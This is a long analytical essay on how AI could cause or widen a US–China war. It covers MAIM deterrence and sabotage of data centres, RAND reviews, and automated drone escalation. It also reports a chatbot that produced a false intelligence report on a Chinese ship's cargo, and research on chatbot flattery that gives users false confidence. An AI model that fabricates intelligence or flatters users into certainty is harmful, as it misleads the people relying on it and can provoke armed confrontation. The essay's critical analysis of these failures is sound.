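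Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, but likens war between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. This protects China's survival better than its other interests, because China cares most about surviving. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help a state seize or hold less vital territory, so AI might determine who controls Taiwan without threatening the government in Beijing. That would be a heavy loss for Chinese leaders, but a much smaller one than the theory of MAIM requires.

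In the same volume, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than the truth about it. Few leaders now seem to hold the belief that would make an attack attractive. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, cites reports that Chinese experts treat the competition as gradual and do not see a moment of deep strategic disadvantage approaching. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, though this would change if one side's AI were visibly speeding up its own development. Delaney expects Chinese awareness to grow and puts the chance that China will come to expect disempowerment at about 70 per cent.

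In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) describes a RAND study that puts the odds of preventive attack highest when leaders expect explosive growth, a decisive military advantage, rapid change and a lasting reward for coming first. Because the risk depends on what leaders believe, Clark points out, teaching policymakers how powerful AI might become could make war more likely. Executives and officials who talk about "winning" AI, as though there were one finish line, could have the same effect, since Beijing can hear them too.

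### Could it see the moment coming?

Satellite pictures don't show what a data centre's computers are doing, so Beijing would need spies to find out, and Delaney doubts that American laboratories are secure enough to keep them out. But even if Beijing knew exactly what a model can do today, it would still have to guess how the next version will affect the balance of power.

A rival considering an attack also has no obvious point at which to act, because a laboratory can add computers and automate its research gradually, with no single step that looks worth a war. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that each side would therefore watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

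Delaney replies that a vague threat can still deter. Russian pilots don't know exactly what would make NATO shoot them down, but they would probably take more risks if they knew NATO would never fire. The comparison makes MAIM look somewhat more workable than it is. Both sides can watch a jet cross a border on radar, and the pilot can turn round. If Beijing wrongly concluded that an American laboratory was about to succeed, the laboratory might not know it had done anything to provoke an attack, and so might not back down.

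A faster race could strengthen or weaken this premise. In another chapter of the volume, Sarah Kreps thinks the long, unclear period before advanced AI arrives is the most dangerous, and that a faster and more open race might cause fewer misjudgements. Miles Brundage, also in the volume, thinks a fast race makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. Openness probably affects the risk of preventive war more than speed does, because a fast, secret race would give a frightened government little information and little time.

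### Would sabotage work?

Delaney lists the sabotage options in order of severity, from cyberattacks and deniable damage, such as paying criminals to cut cables, to killing researchers and then missile strikes. The most severe is nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would destroy electronics across the United States. Delaney counts the sabotage as successful if it delays American AI by at least six months.

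Rehman and colleagues think the threat fails because neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney points out that an attacker might not need to hit so many, because the most advanced computing is in relatively few places. China could even claim to have hidden malicious code in an American model. If the United States couldn't disprove the claim, it might not dare to use the model in a weapon.

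The attacker's formula suggests that the lowest rungs would be the hardest to deter. If the attacker gains 100 from success and loses only 1 from a failed cyberattack, the break-even chance of success is about 1 per cent. Mueller makes the same point without the numbers, arguing that an attack that risks little is worth trying even if it will probably fail. Governments should therefore expect attempts at sabotage whether or not MAIM is right. Those attempts might not stop a well-run project, and a state whose low-risk methods failed would have to choose between giving up and launching a much more violent attack.

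The sharpest practical disagreement is about whether to protect data centres. For MAIM to work, they have to stay vulnerable, as cities did in the Cold War. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might want laboratories to avoid the highest level of cybersecurity and to put data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people. Mazarr wants AI facilities to be hidden, spread out and hardened, because the Cold War superpowers avoided war when neither could gain by striking first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if projects can resist sabotage but not missiles, only the missile threat is left and the balance becomes unstable.

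Mazarr's comparison is better for a state that only wants to avoid being attacked. It doesn't help a rival that fears what the protected data centre will produce. Hardening the data centre makes an attack less likely to succeed, but it also worsens the commitment problem, since nobody could stop the project later.

### Would the leader back down?

The United States has strong reasons to avoid a nuclear war over AI research. Delaney thinks voters would care much more about avoiding such a war than about dominating China, and puts the chance that Washington would back down at about 60 per cent. China would almost certainly have to restrain its own AI too, because sabotaging American laboratories while racing ahead at home would invite retaliation.

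Threatening that retaliation in advance might not deter sabotage. Mueller notes that Washington may not be able to prove who caused a power cut or a spoiled training run. Threatening equal damage might also fail, since a state losing the race could willingly accept damage to its own AI industry in exchange for damage to a better one. The United States would then have to threaten something worse, and Beijing might doubt that Washington would go to war over a few damaged computers.

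Delaney multiplies the estimates for the main steps of the argument. There is a 70 per cent chance that China expects disempowerment, a 60 per cent chance that it then carries out successful sabotage, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States then backs down:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

So Delaney gives MAIM about a one-in-four chance of slowing AI in the way its supporters expect. Accepting the figures behind that estimate also means accepting a chance of about 17 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. These are one analyst's guesses, and they probably overstate China's willingness to attack, since there is little sign that Beijing thinks this way.

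In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics of MAIM by arguing that powerful states would threaten sabotage anyway, so it is sensible to make those threats more stable. That is a good reply if states do come to fear disempowerment. Until then, a government that adopted MAIM would be announcing a plan to attack its rival's industry on unclear evidence, which could create the fear the policy was meant to manage.

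A Chinese attack on an American data centre is hard to imagine in peacetime, but much easier to imagine once the two countries are sinking each other's ships in a war over Taiwan. Both Delaney and Mueller raise this possibility. AI also raises Taiwan's value, because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. AI rivalry between the United States and China is more likely to widen a war that began over Taiwan than to start one by itself.

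### RAND's review of six routes to war

In July 2025 four researchers at RAND, Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, published *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. RAND summarises the six:

1. AI gives a state a large military or economic advantage, and its leaders see a chance for aggression.
2. Leaders fear that a rival will gain such an advantage and attack to prevent it.
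3. AI makes war cheaper in lives and money, so leaders are readier to start one.
4. AI causes economic and social upheaval, and leaders start a conflict abroad to distract from it.
5. AI takes military action that nobody intended.
6. AI gives leaders wrong or very aggressive advice.

The researchers judged that none of these was likely to lead directly to a major war. Leaders usually try to manage crises rather than escalate them, and nuclear weapons discourage aggression. Institutions, human oversight and crisis procedures also reduce the risk.

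Nuclear deterrence works against the first three routes regardless of advances in AI, as long as retaliation remains secure. Human oversight is a weaker reassurance against the last two, because AI may erode it by leaving people less time to think. The phrase "unlikely to directly trigger" also leaves room for an indirect role. For example, AI could make a crisis over Taiwan harder to settle, and war could follow.

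*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later RAND study by Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, examined the risk of preventive war in three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. It found a low probability of war overall, but a state trying to keep a monopoly on AGI was relatively more likely to attack than one trying to stop a rival from getting a monopoly.

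That result moves some of the danger from the weaker side to the stronger one, which makes sense because a state that already has AGI knows what it would lose and may also have better tools for an attack. A state that is behind has to act on a forecast, and it may be content to follow. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to let American firms do the expensive early work and then apply the results faster than they can. A Chinese government with that plan would want to spy on American laboratories but would have reason not to bomb them, since it would depend on their work.

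*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* accepts that nuclear powers are unlikely to fight over what looks like harmless research. But it notes that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and leaders who saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself might take a similar risk.

*Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2023), a RAND doctoral dissertation, offers a little evidence on whether robotic weapons make war easier to start. It tested whether they made the Russian public more willing to support a military intervention and found no significant effect. Moral arguments had the most influence. This is only slightly reassuring, since the Russian government does not need much public enthusiasm to start a war.

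The RAND publications have overlapping authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among researchers who had never worked together. Mueller helped write the review of the six routes, the commentary against MAIM, the chapter on perceptions and the 2026 paper on resilience, and Burdette worked on both the review and the preventive-attack study.

### When the leader expects a cheap victory

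The danger for the side that is ahead is that it will overestimate the value of attacking. Suppose success is worth 100, and a government believes that AI gives it a 0.6 chance of success and has reduced the loss from failure to 30. It expects an attack to be worth 60 − 12 = 48. If the true chance is 0.35 and the true loss from failure is 120, the attack is worth 35 − 78 = −43. Software that does very well in exercises can cause both errors by leading planners to overlook how the enemy might respond.

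In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Alex Weisiger (2025), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that even a much more intelligent military would struggle to win quickly, because the easiest route through good defences would "still be far from free". He gives two reasons. First, enemies can make themselves unpredictable. If a defender flips a coin to decide which of two roads to guard, even the cleverest attacker will run into the defence half the time. Second, enemies adapt. In Ukraine, both armies answered drones with jamming and simple nets, and each new device became a target for the other side.

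Germany's plan for defeating France in 1940 was a gamble, although its success in six weeks makes it look like the best example of clever strategy winning a war. If French and British generals had recognised the plan sooner and sent forces to the Ardennes, they could have cut off and surrounded the advancing Germans. Weisiger argues that an AI might have recommended the same plan as the best available, but that this would not have made it any safer.

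The victory over France then encouraged German leaders to make a much bigger mistake. They invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 expecting to win within months, but they underestimated how many divisions the Soviets could raise and how far German supply lines would stretch. The war lasted almost four years and ended in Germany's defeat. Russia made a similar mistake on a smaller scale in 2022, when it tried and failed to take Kyiv within days.

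AI might also help defenders more than attackers. Fearon expects better targeting to favour defence on land, because attackers have to leave cover and move. A fleet crossing the Taiwan Strait would be even more exposed. Fearon also thinks cyberattacks could make leaders more cautious, because commanders couldn't be sure that an enemy hadn't already broken into the systems their plans depended on. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* is gloomier, warning that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were compromised. Which view is right depends on whether leaders suspect their own software, and confident leaders are less likely to suspect it.

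### What a war against a weaker state shows

American planners can learn from the recent war with Iran, although Iran is much weaker than China. If the Pentagon keeps honest records, they can learn how quickly American forces use up missiles and how often the software misidentifies a target.

The Iran case shows much less about a war with China, because Iran couldn't destroy American satellites in large numbers, jam communications across a whole theatre or threaten American cities with nuclear weapons. Weisiger expects AI to widen the gap between modern armed forces and those unprepared to fight them, but to give a smaller advantage against another advanced military. Two advanced militaries would have so much firepower that no system would survive for long, so the winner might be whichever side could replace its losses faster.

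Failures against a weak opponent are more informative than successes. If American forces couldn't stop Iran from attacking them after nine months, there is little reason to expect them to force a much stronger country to give in quickly. Their success in finding Iranian launchers is weaker evidence that they could find China's, because China has more ways to hide them. Even the failures must be interpreted carefully, since some have nothing to do with AI. The United States defeated the armies of Iraq and Afghanistan quickly but couldn't impose the governments it wanted. Weisiger thinks AI could make that harder, because people who suspect that every friendly message is machine-made propaganda may resist an occupier more stubbornly.

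A government's war plans are the best place to look for overconfidence. A sound plan for a war over Taiwan would cover fighting into the fourth month, with enough missiles to last that long, and would include a fallback in case the software fails or the enemy learns to fool it. A plan that relies on China giving in after the first wave of strikes, and cites Iran as the reason to expect this, has the same flaw as Germany's 1941 plan to invade the Soviet Union.

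## Checking how false AI-made intelligence could start a crisis

Officers who receive an alarming intelligence report during a war may have only hours to check it, whereas planners can spend months looking for mistakes in a war plan. Lillis and Cohen (2026) report that American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026 because of a chatbot's error (*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN, 18 September).

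### The Chinese ship

During the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo list of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret intelligence from intercepted communications and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated widely within the military.

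The military prepared to intercept the ship. In the CNN passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board. One of them and a third source said military planes were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, learned that AI had helped produce it, and found the error.

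| Step | What happened | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | The military had signals intelligence and public data on the ship | No known fault |
| Analysis | The chatbot misidentified the cargo | No |
| The analyst's own check | The analyst accepted the answer | No |
| Writing the report | AI put the finding into the standard format | No, because this hid where it came from |
| Circulation | The report spread and forces began to prepare | No |
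| Final review | Officials went back to the underlying intelligence | Yes, but very late |

The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. An officer would probably have been wary of a chatbot's answer, but would assume that an analyst had weighed the sources behind a formatted report.

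Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the model misled people while under direct human supervision. Having a person involved at each step was therefore not enough. Someone found the error by going back to the evidence. If a rule required that check, the military had a working safeguard, though an uncomfortably late one, but it was just lucky if the check happened only because one officer was suspicious.

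CNN's account rests on four unnamed people. Its two most quoted phrases, that the intelligence report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war", both came from one of them. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN also did not specify what the ship was really carrying or where it was going. A defence official neither confirmed nor denied the story to Ornedo (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, 2026), citing a policy of not commenting on specific intelligence reports.

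Many other outlets repeated the story, but they relied on CNN, so their reports don't confirm it. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate. Their letter also cites public reports, and IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material they released does not independently establish what happened. Four sources are decent evidence that something like this took place, but the details could easily change until the inspectors report.

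The claim about nearly starting a war is the weakest part. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship spent weeks at sea before inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. Washington refused to apologise and Beijing was furious, but nobody fired a shot. However, that search took place in port with China's agreement, whereas in 2026 armed Americans would have boarded the ship during a war. A serious diplomatic crisis still seems much more likely than a war, unless someone on either side had started shooting.

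Beijing would have seen the boarding but not the error behind it. Washington could have explained, perhaps through a channel set up for such incidents, that a chatbot had made a mistake. But Fearon's point about easily made claims applies here, because a government caught searching the wrong ship has a reason to blame its software whether or not the software was at fault.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

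On 26 September 1983, computers in a bunker south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm, though he later said he had been only about 50 per cent sure.

Petrov had three reasons to distrust the computer's warning. An American first strike would presumably involve hundreds of missiles, but the computer showed only five. Ground radars showed none. The satellite warning system was also new, and Petrov knew it had problems. The satellites had in fact mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for the glow of missile engines.

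Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and the officers above him might have doubted the alarm too, so accounts that credit him alone with saving the world are probably exaggerated. Still, he was in a better position than the people who read the report on the Chinese ship. He knew that his warning came from a machine, while they apparently did not know that AI had written their report. He also had a clear idea of what a real attack would look like, and five missiles did not fit it. The ship report gave its readers no similar reason for doubt, because a single merchant ship with a suspicious cargo is what they would expect smuggling to look like.

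The size of a reported attack doesn't always show whether it is real, either. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live computers at the American air-defence headquarters in Colorado, and the screens showed a full-scale Soviet attack of a believable size. Officers discovered the mistake by checking the satellites and radars directly, none of which had detected a launch.

In both the 1979 and 1983 false alarms, an independent sensor correctly showed no attack. Checking such a sensor takes a few minutes, which a state would not have if its forces acted automatically on the first warning.

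### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose that software screens 100,000 cargo records, of which five are real cases of nuclear smuggling. It catches 95 per cent of real cases and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of innocent ones. It will then produce about five true alarms and about 100 false ones:

share of alarms that are true = true alarms / (true alarms + false alarms) = 4.75 / (4.75 + 100) ≈ 5%

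Even with a system that clears 999 of every 1,000 innocent ships, about 21 of every 22 boardings would be mistakes if the navy boarded every flagged ship, because nearly all the ships are innocent.

A human reviewer can help a lot. Imagine one who rejects 90 per cent of the false alarms and mistakenly rejects 5 per cent of the true ones:

| Who checks the alarms | True alarms left | False alarms left | Share that are true |
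|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.75 | 100 | 5% |
| One good reviewer | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |
| Two good reviewers working independently | 4.3 | 1 | 81% |
| One reviewer who rejects only half the false alarms | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |

Even after one good review, an alarm has only a 31 per cent chance of being true. That justifies finding out where the ship loaded its cargo, but not boarding it. A second reviewer helps only if they start again from the evidence. If they just read the first reviewer's approval and add a signature, the alarm is no more likely to be true than it was after the first review.

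The share of alarms that are true also depends on why analysts checked the ship. If they run the same software only on ships that a reliable informant has named, and one in ten of those is a real case, about 99 per cent of alarms will be true.

An AI advantage can make this problem worse. When screening was slow, analysts had to choose which records to examine. Suppose they picked the 1,000 most suspicious, which included three of the five real cases. At the same error rates, they would get about three true alarms and one false one. Screening all 100,000 records would find about two more real cases but add about 99 false alarms. A state with better software can therefore find more real threats but have less reason to act on any one alarm, unless it also hires more reviewers.

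### Why reviewers let errors through

Whether a real reviewer would reject 90 per cent of false alarms depends partly on automation bias. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied how 9,000 adults used a machine's advice in a military task. The participants came from the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Sweden.

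Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn also varied whether they described the adviser as highly competent or less competent. They were looking for automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people ignore good advice because it comes from a machine.

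People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and how the adviser was described also affected how much people relied on it.

These were ordinary adults with nothing at stake, and trained analysts might do better. But the pattern is worrying for a military that is handing out AI tools quickly, because a short course could move staff from suspicion to overconfidence. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, announced a strategy to create an "AI-first" force. CNN reported that organisations within the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI systems, with no single standard for verifying their output.

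Chatbots may be harder to doubt than older kinds of automation. Defense One describes research at Wharton, published in January 2026, in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results. They relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper from February 2026 found that chatbots' flattery gives users false confidence and keeps them within their existing biases. An analyst who already suspects a ship and asks a leading question about it is especially exposed to this.

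Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, put some of the blame on how human the output seems. They argue that readers take it for the result of reasoning, when a language model is predicting which symbol is likely to come next. They write that such systems "always make things up", and that the result is sometimes true. This is a little overstated, since testers can measure how often a model is right about a given kind of question, and some models are right very often. But fluent writing doesn't show which answers are right, because a false report on a ship's cargo reads as well as a true one.

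*AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (Geo News, 2026) reports a warning from CNN's sources that pressure to produce intelligence faster could lead analysts to accept AI's conclusions without enough checking. The sources also said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, made nearly the same point about speed and verification in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026). That article appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with a motive to publicize American mistakes, but Shen's point is consistent with what the American sources said.

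### When several reports agree

A commander who doubts one report will look for another that supports it. A second system with the same error rates could examine the 100,000 cargo records using different data. If its errors were unrelated to the first system's, both would flag only about one innocent ship in a million, and about 98 per cent of the ships they both flagged would be real cases. If the second system relied only on the first one's report, the figure would still be 5 per cent.

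Intelligence agencies relied on false information long before chatbots. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American military intelligence service circulated almost 100 reports about mobile biological weapons laboratories. All of them came from one Iraqi informant, codenamed Curveball, who had invented the laboratories.

AI makes a false report easier to repeat, even when nobody involved is dishonest or especially careless. Once the report is in a shared database, another analyst's chatbot can find it and use it in a new report, with different wording and a different agency's name. A third chatbot might then find both reports.

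Separate data may not solve the problem if the agencies use the same model. A former senior US official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff". If so, two agencies could ask seemingly different chatbots about the same ambiguous cargo and get the same wrong answer.

### When a rival plants the error

The calculations so far treat errors as accidents, but a rival can also cause them on purpose. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warns that adversaries could use faked audio or video during a crisis to make a leader appear to say things they never said. They could also use language models to produce disinformation that distorts the indicators an intelligence service watches for signs of attack, or even a military's internal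 messages.

Public data is the easiest place to plant something false. A ship's crew can broadcast a false position, and a company can publish a false description of its cargo. If a chatbot gives such material the same weight as an intercepted message, an outsider can influence a secret report without breaking into any secret system. A third country that wanted Washington and Beijing to quarrel could also do this, by inventing a suspicious cargo for a Chinese ship.

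A low rate of accidental errors offers little protection against deliberate deception. A deceiver can try hundreds of false documents on a similar model and use the one that works best. The software's 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate was measured on ordinary ships, whose owners were not trying to look like smugglers.

Shanahan also worries that such errors could reach nuclear decision-makers even if a government keeps AI out of its nuclear command system. The government might still use AI in the ordinary intelligence those decision-makers read, perhaps without their knowing it. The report on the Chinese ship came from outside the nuclear forces, but it was about nuclear weapons and went to people who were ready to act on it. Shanahan wants leaders to require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, in assessments that support nuclear options.

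### Learning to recognise an attack that has never happened

Horowitz's worry about the lack of real nuclear attacks to train on applies especially to warning software. The only two nuclear attacks came from single bombers in 1945. Engineers can use missile tests and simulations, but a simulation contains only what its designers thought to include. The Soviet designers evidently had not prepared their system for sunlight on high clouds at that angle.

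This makes the software's catch rate unknowable. A developer's claim that a system would detect 95 per cent of attacks can only refer to simulated ones. False alarms are easier to measure because the system runs every day, but a clean record may be luck. A system that averages one false alarm a year has about a 6 per cent chance of running for 1,000 days without any. Officers who had come to trust it over that time would be badly prepared for its first false alarm.

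### The school in Minab

There was also an error in the Iran war that involved no fabrication. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school and its grounds in the Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

The United States had once classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database, and the imagery they used was seven years old. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual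 entries, and its automated replacement is years late.

How much AI contributed is still unclear. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site as a target, but the Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) describes AI's role as unresolved. The headline of Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) names only AI, but the article summarises four causes that Bloomberg attributed to the investigators: flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI.

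People working without AI could have made the same mistake from the same database. In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency, and American databases still had the embassy at its old address. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, and many Chinese people never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

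AI does add speed. Having one analyst spend half an hour on each of the roughly 1,000 first-day targets would take 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. Haste is probably a weaker explanation for the school than for targets later in the war, because planners had time to prepare the first day's list. Commanders can also use target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it.

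In a war with China, an outdated entry could have much worse results. If a missile base had switched from conventional to nuclear missiles, and the note about the change was stored in an unconnected system, American forces could attack China's nuclear forces without knowing it. Chinese leaders would be unlikely to guess that a database error had caused the attack.

### Can AI catch the errors that people make?

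Defenders of military AI can argue that the school strike shows the need for more of it. Software can check a 900th target without the boredom a human reviewer might feel, and it can compare every entry in a database with other records. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag questionable sites for a person to examine. Central Command evidently agrees, as it has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

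That decision shows what commanders expect from AI. It is too early to know whether they are right, but the historical evidence is discouraging. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early American experiments with military AI in Somalia reduced harm, and civilian harm rose. This doesn't prove that AI was responsible, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began. The software was also far cruder than today's.

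The reply is still a good one when AI is used to find reasons to stop. Suppose that ten of 1,000 targets are really civilian buildings. A checking program flags eight of them, but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the genuine military sites, or about 50. Most of its alarms are false, as with the cargo ships. But each false alarm takes up half an hour of an analyst's time and perhaps delays a strike, whereas a false alarm about a Chinese ship could have led to an armed boarding. The staff would have about 58 sites to examine closely instead of 1,000.

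The program would miss two civilian buildings, and automation bias could put those two at greater risk than before, because staff may stop checking sites the program has cleared. The program also can't compare records it can't access. Connecting the 2019 note to the target database might have saved the school without any AI.

### Questions for the reviewer

A reviewer who receives an alarming report and has an hour to spend on it could ask:

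1. Did AI produce any of this, including the wording? If nobody knows, the reviewer should assume that it did.
2. What do the original records show? For the Chinese ship, that means reading the manifest and the intercepted messages themselves.
3. Why did anyone look at this ship? An alarm about a ship that an informant named is worth far more than one from a search of every ship at sea.
4. How often is the system wrong about this kind of question, and who measured it? A score from the supplier, or from a different task, is not much help.
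5. Do the other reports that agree with this one have their own evidence? They may share a source, a database or a model.
6. How old is the newest evidence, and could another system hold a correction?
7. Could someone have planted this, and who would gain if we believed it?
8. What else would we see if it were true? Petrov expected hundreds of missiles and an echo on the radar. A real shipment of nuclear components should have a sender, a buyer and a payment.
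9. What would we lose by waiting? If the ship is four days from port, there is time to ask all the other questions first.

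## Checking how automated or AI-advised responses could escalate a crisis

Officers have time to ask questions about a ship four days from port, but not about a missile 30 seconds from a warship, so navies let software do much of the work of shooting such missiles down. Some military software acts by itself when something meets a preset rule, while other software only advises a person, who decides what to do. Software that acts by itself could start a fight before anyone can stop it. People keep that chance when software only advises them, but its advice may steer them towards force.

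### When two automated forces meet

Suppose that Chinese and American drones patrol the same waters near Taiwan, and that each side's software is allowed to respond to a hostile act without human approval. A Chinese drone jams an American drone's radio. The American software classifies this as an attack and jams back. The Chinese software sends more drones, one of them comes too close, and an American drone fires. The drones have followed their programmed rules at every step, without anyone in Beijing or Washington approving the escalation.

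Whether leaders can step in depends on the pace:

exchanges during a call = length of the call / time per exchange

If the two presidents need ten minutes on the phone to agree to stop, and the drones exchange fire every 30 seconds, 20 exchanges take place during the call. Crewed ships whose captains ask for orders might take an hour per exchange, in which case the presidents would agree before the next one.

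The damage done in 20 exchanges depends on how each side's rules compare a reply with the blow it answers. If the first blow has a strength of 1:

| Each reply is | Strength of the 20th reply |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent weaker | 0.12 |
| equal | 1 |
| 10 per cent stronger | 6.7 |
| 20 per cent stronger | 38 |

Neither government can know in advance which row applies to it, because each side keeps its rules secret and can test its software only against a guess about the other's. Even equal replies carry some risk. If each exchange has a 2 per cent chance of hitting an unintended target, such as a crewed ship, the chance of at least one such hit in 20 exchanges is about 33 per cent.

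Stock markets have had a similar problem. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive the Dow Jones index down by about 9 per cent at its lowest point, and the index regained most of the loss within the hour. Software at a Chicago futures exchange paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, after which the contract's price began to recover. Traders accept an exchange's rules, but no authority could pause two rival navies at once.

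The escalation loop is much weaker if the software may only defend. Shooting down incoming missiles gives the other side little to avenge, but firing back at the launcher kills its crew. Anyone assessing an automated force should therefore ask what it may hit without permission and how long a person would need to switch it off.

Automation also makes deterrence harder to picture. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation points out that humans will have to deter machines, machines will deter humans, and machines will deter each other. A captain who sees an enemy ship turn away may take this as an offer to stop. Software will do so only if someone has written or trained it to recognise the offer, and a rival cannot know whether anyone has.

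### RAND's wargame

Yuna Wong and colleagues at RAND explored these problems in a wargame for their 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. In the scenario, which Wong describes in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), China was the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems. The researchers wanted to know whether making decisions at machine speed would cause escalation at the same speed.

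In the wargame, the speed of the autonomous systems caused inadvertent escalation, and Wong says the machines escalated in ways that people "didn't expect and couldn't manage". The fighting killed people, and Wong recalls that it was "a different game after that". The team had wondered beforehand whether robots might just destroy each other without anyone caring much.

Players also changed how much their systems could do on their own, to signal resolve and commitment. Giving a system more autonomy signals commitment because the player gives up control, but the player does so when control matters most. A rival may also miss the signal, since it can't easily see a software setting.

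Two other findings seem to conflict. Crewed ships and aircraft may deter better than uncrewed ones, presumably because an attacker knows that a government can't ignore the deaths of its crews. Yet replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment. A single game isn't enough to tell which finding holds for Taiwan.

A single game also can't show how often inadvertent escalation happens. If it occurred in only one such game in ten, RAND could have run that one by chance. Designers of any game about future weapons have to assume how the weapons will behave, so the result partly reflects their assumptions. The researchers called the report exploratory. A co-author warned in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that exaggerated forecasts have too much influence on the debate about military AI. The game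 gives good reason to test for machine-speed escalation before the systems are used in a real crisis, but it is weak evidence about how likely that escalation is.

### The cruiser that shot down an American jet

Shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired a missile at an American fighter that was about to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman. The two crew members ejected, and rescuers picked them up from the Red Sea. The cruiser then fired at a second fighter. Its pilot accelerated hard, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the fighter.

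The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had been firing drones and cruise missiles at the American ships, and the cruiser's crew took the jets for more of the same. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports the findings of the navy's investigation. A great deal had gone wrong at once:

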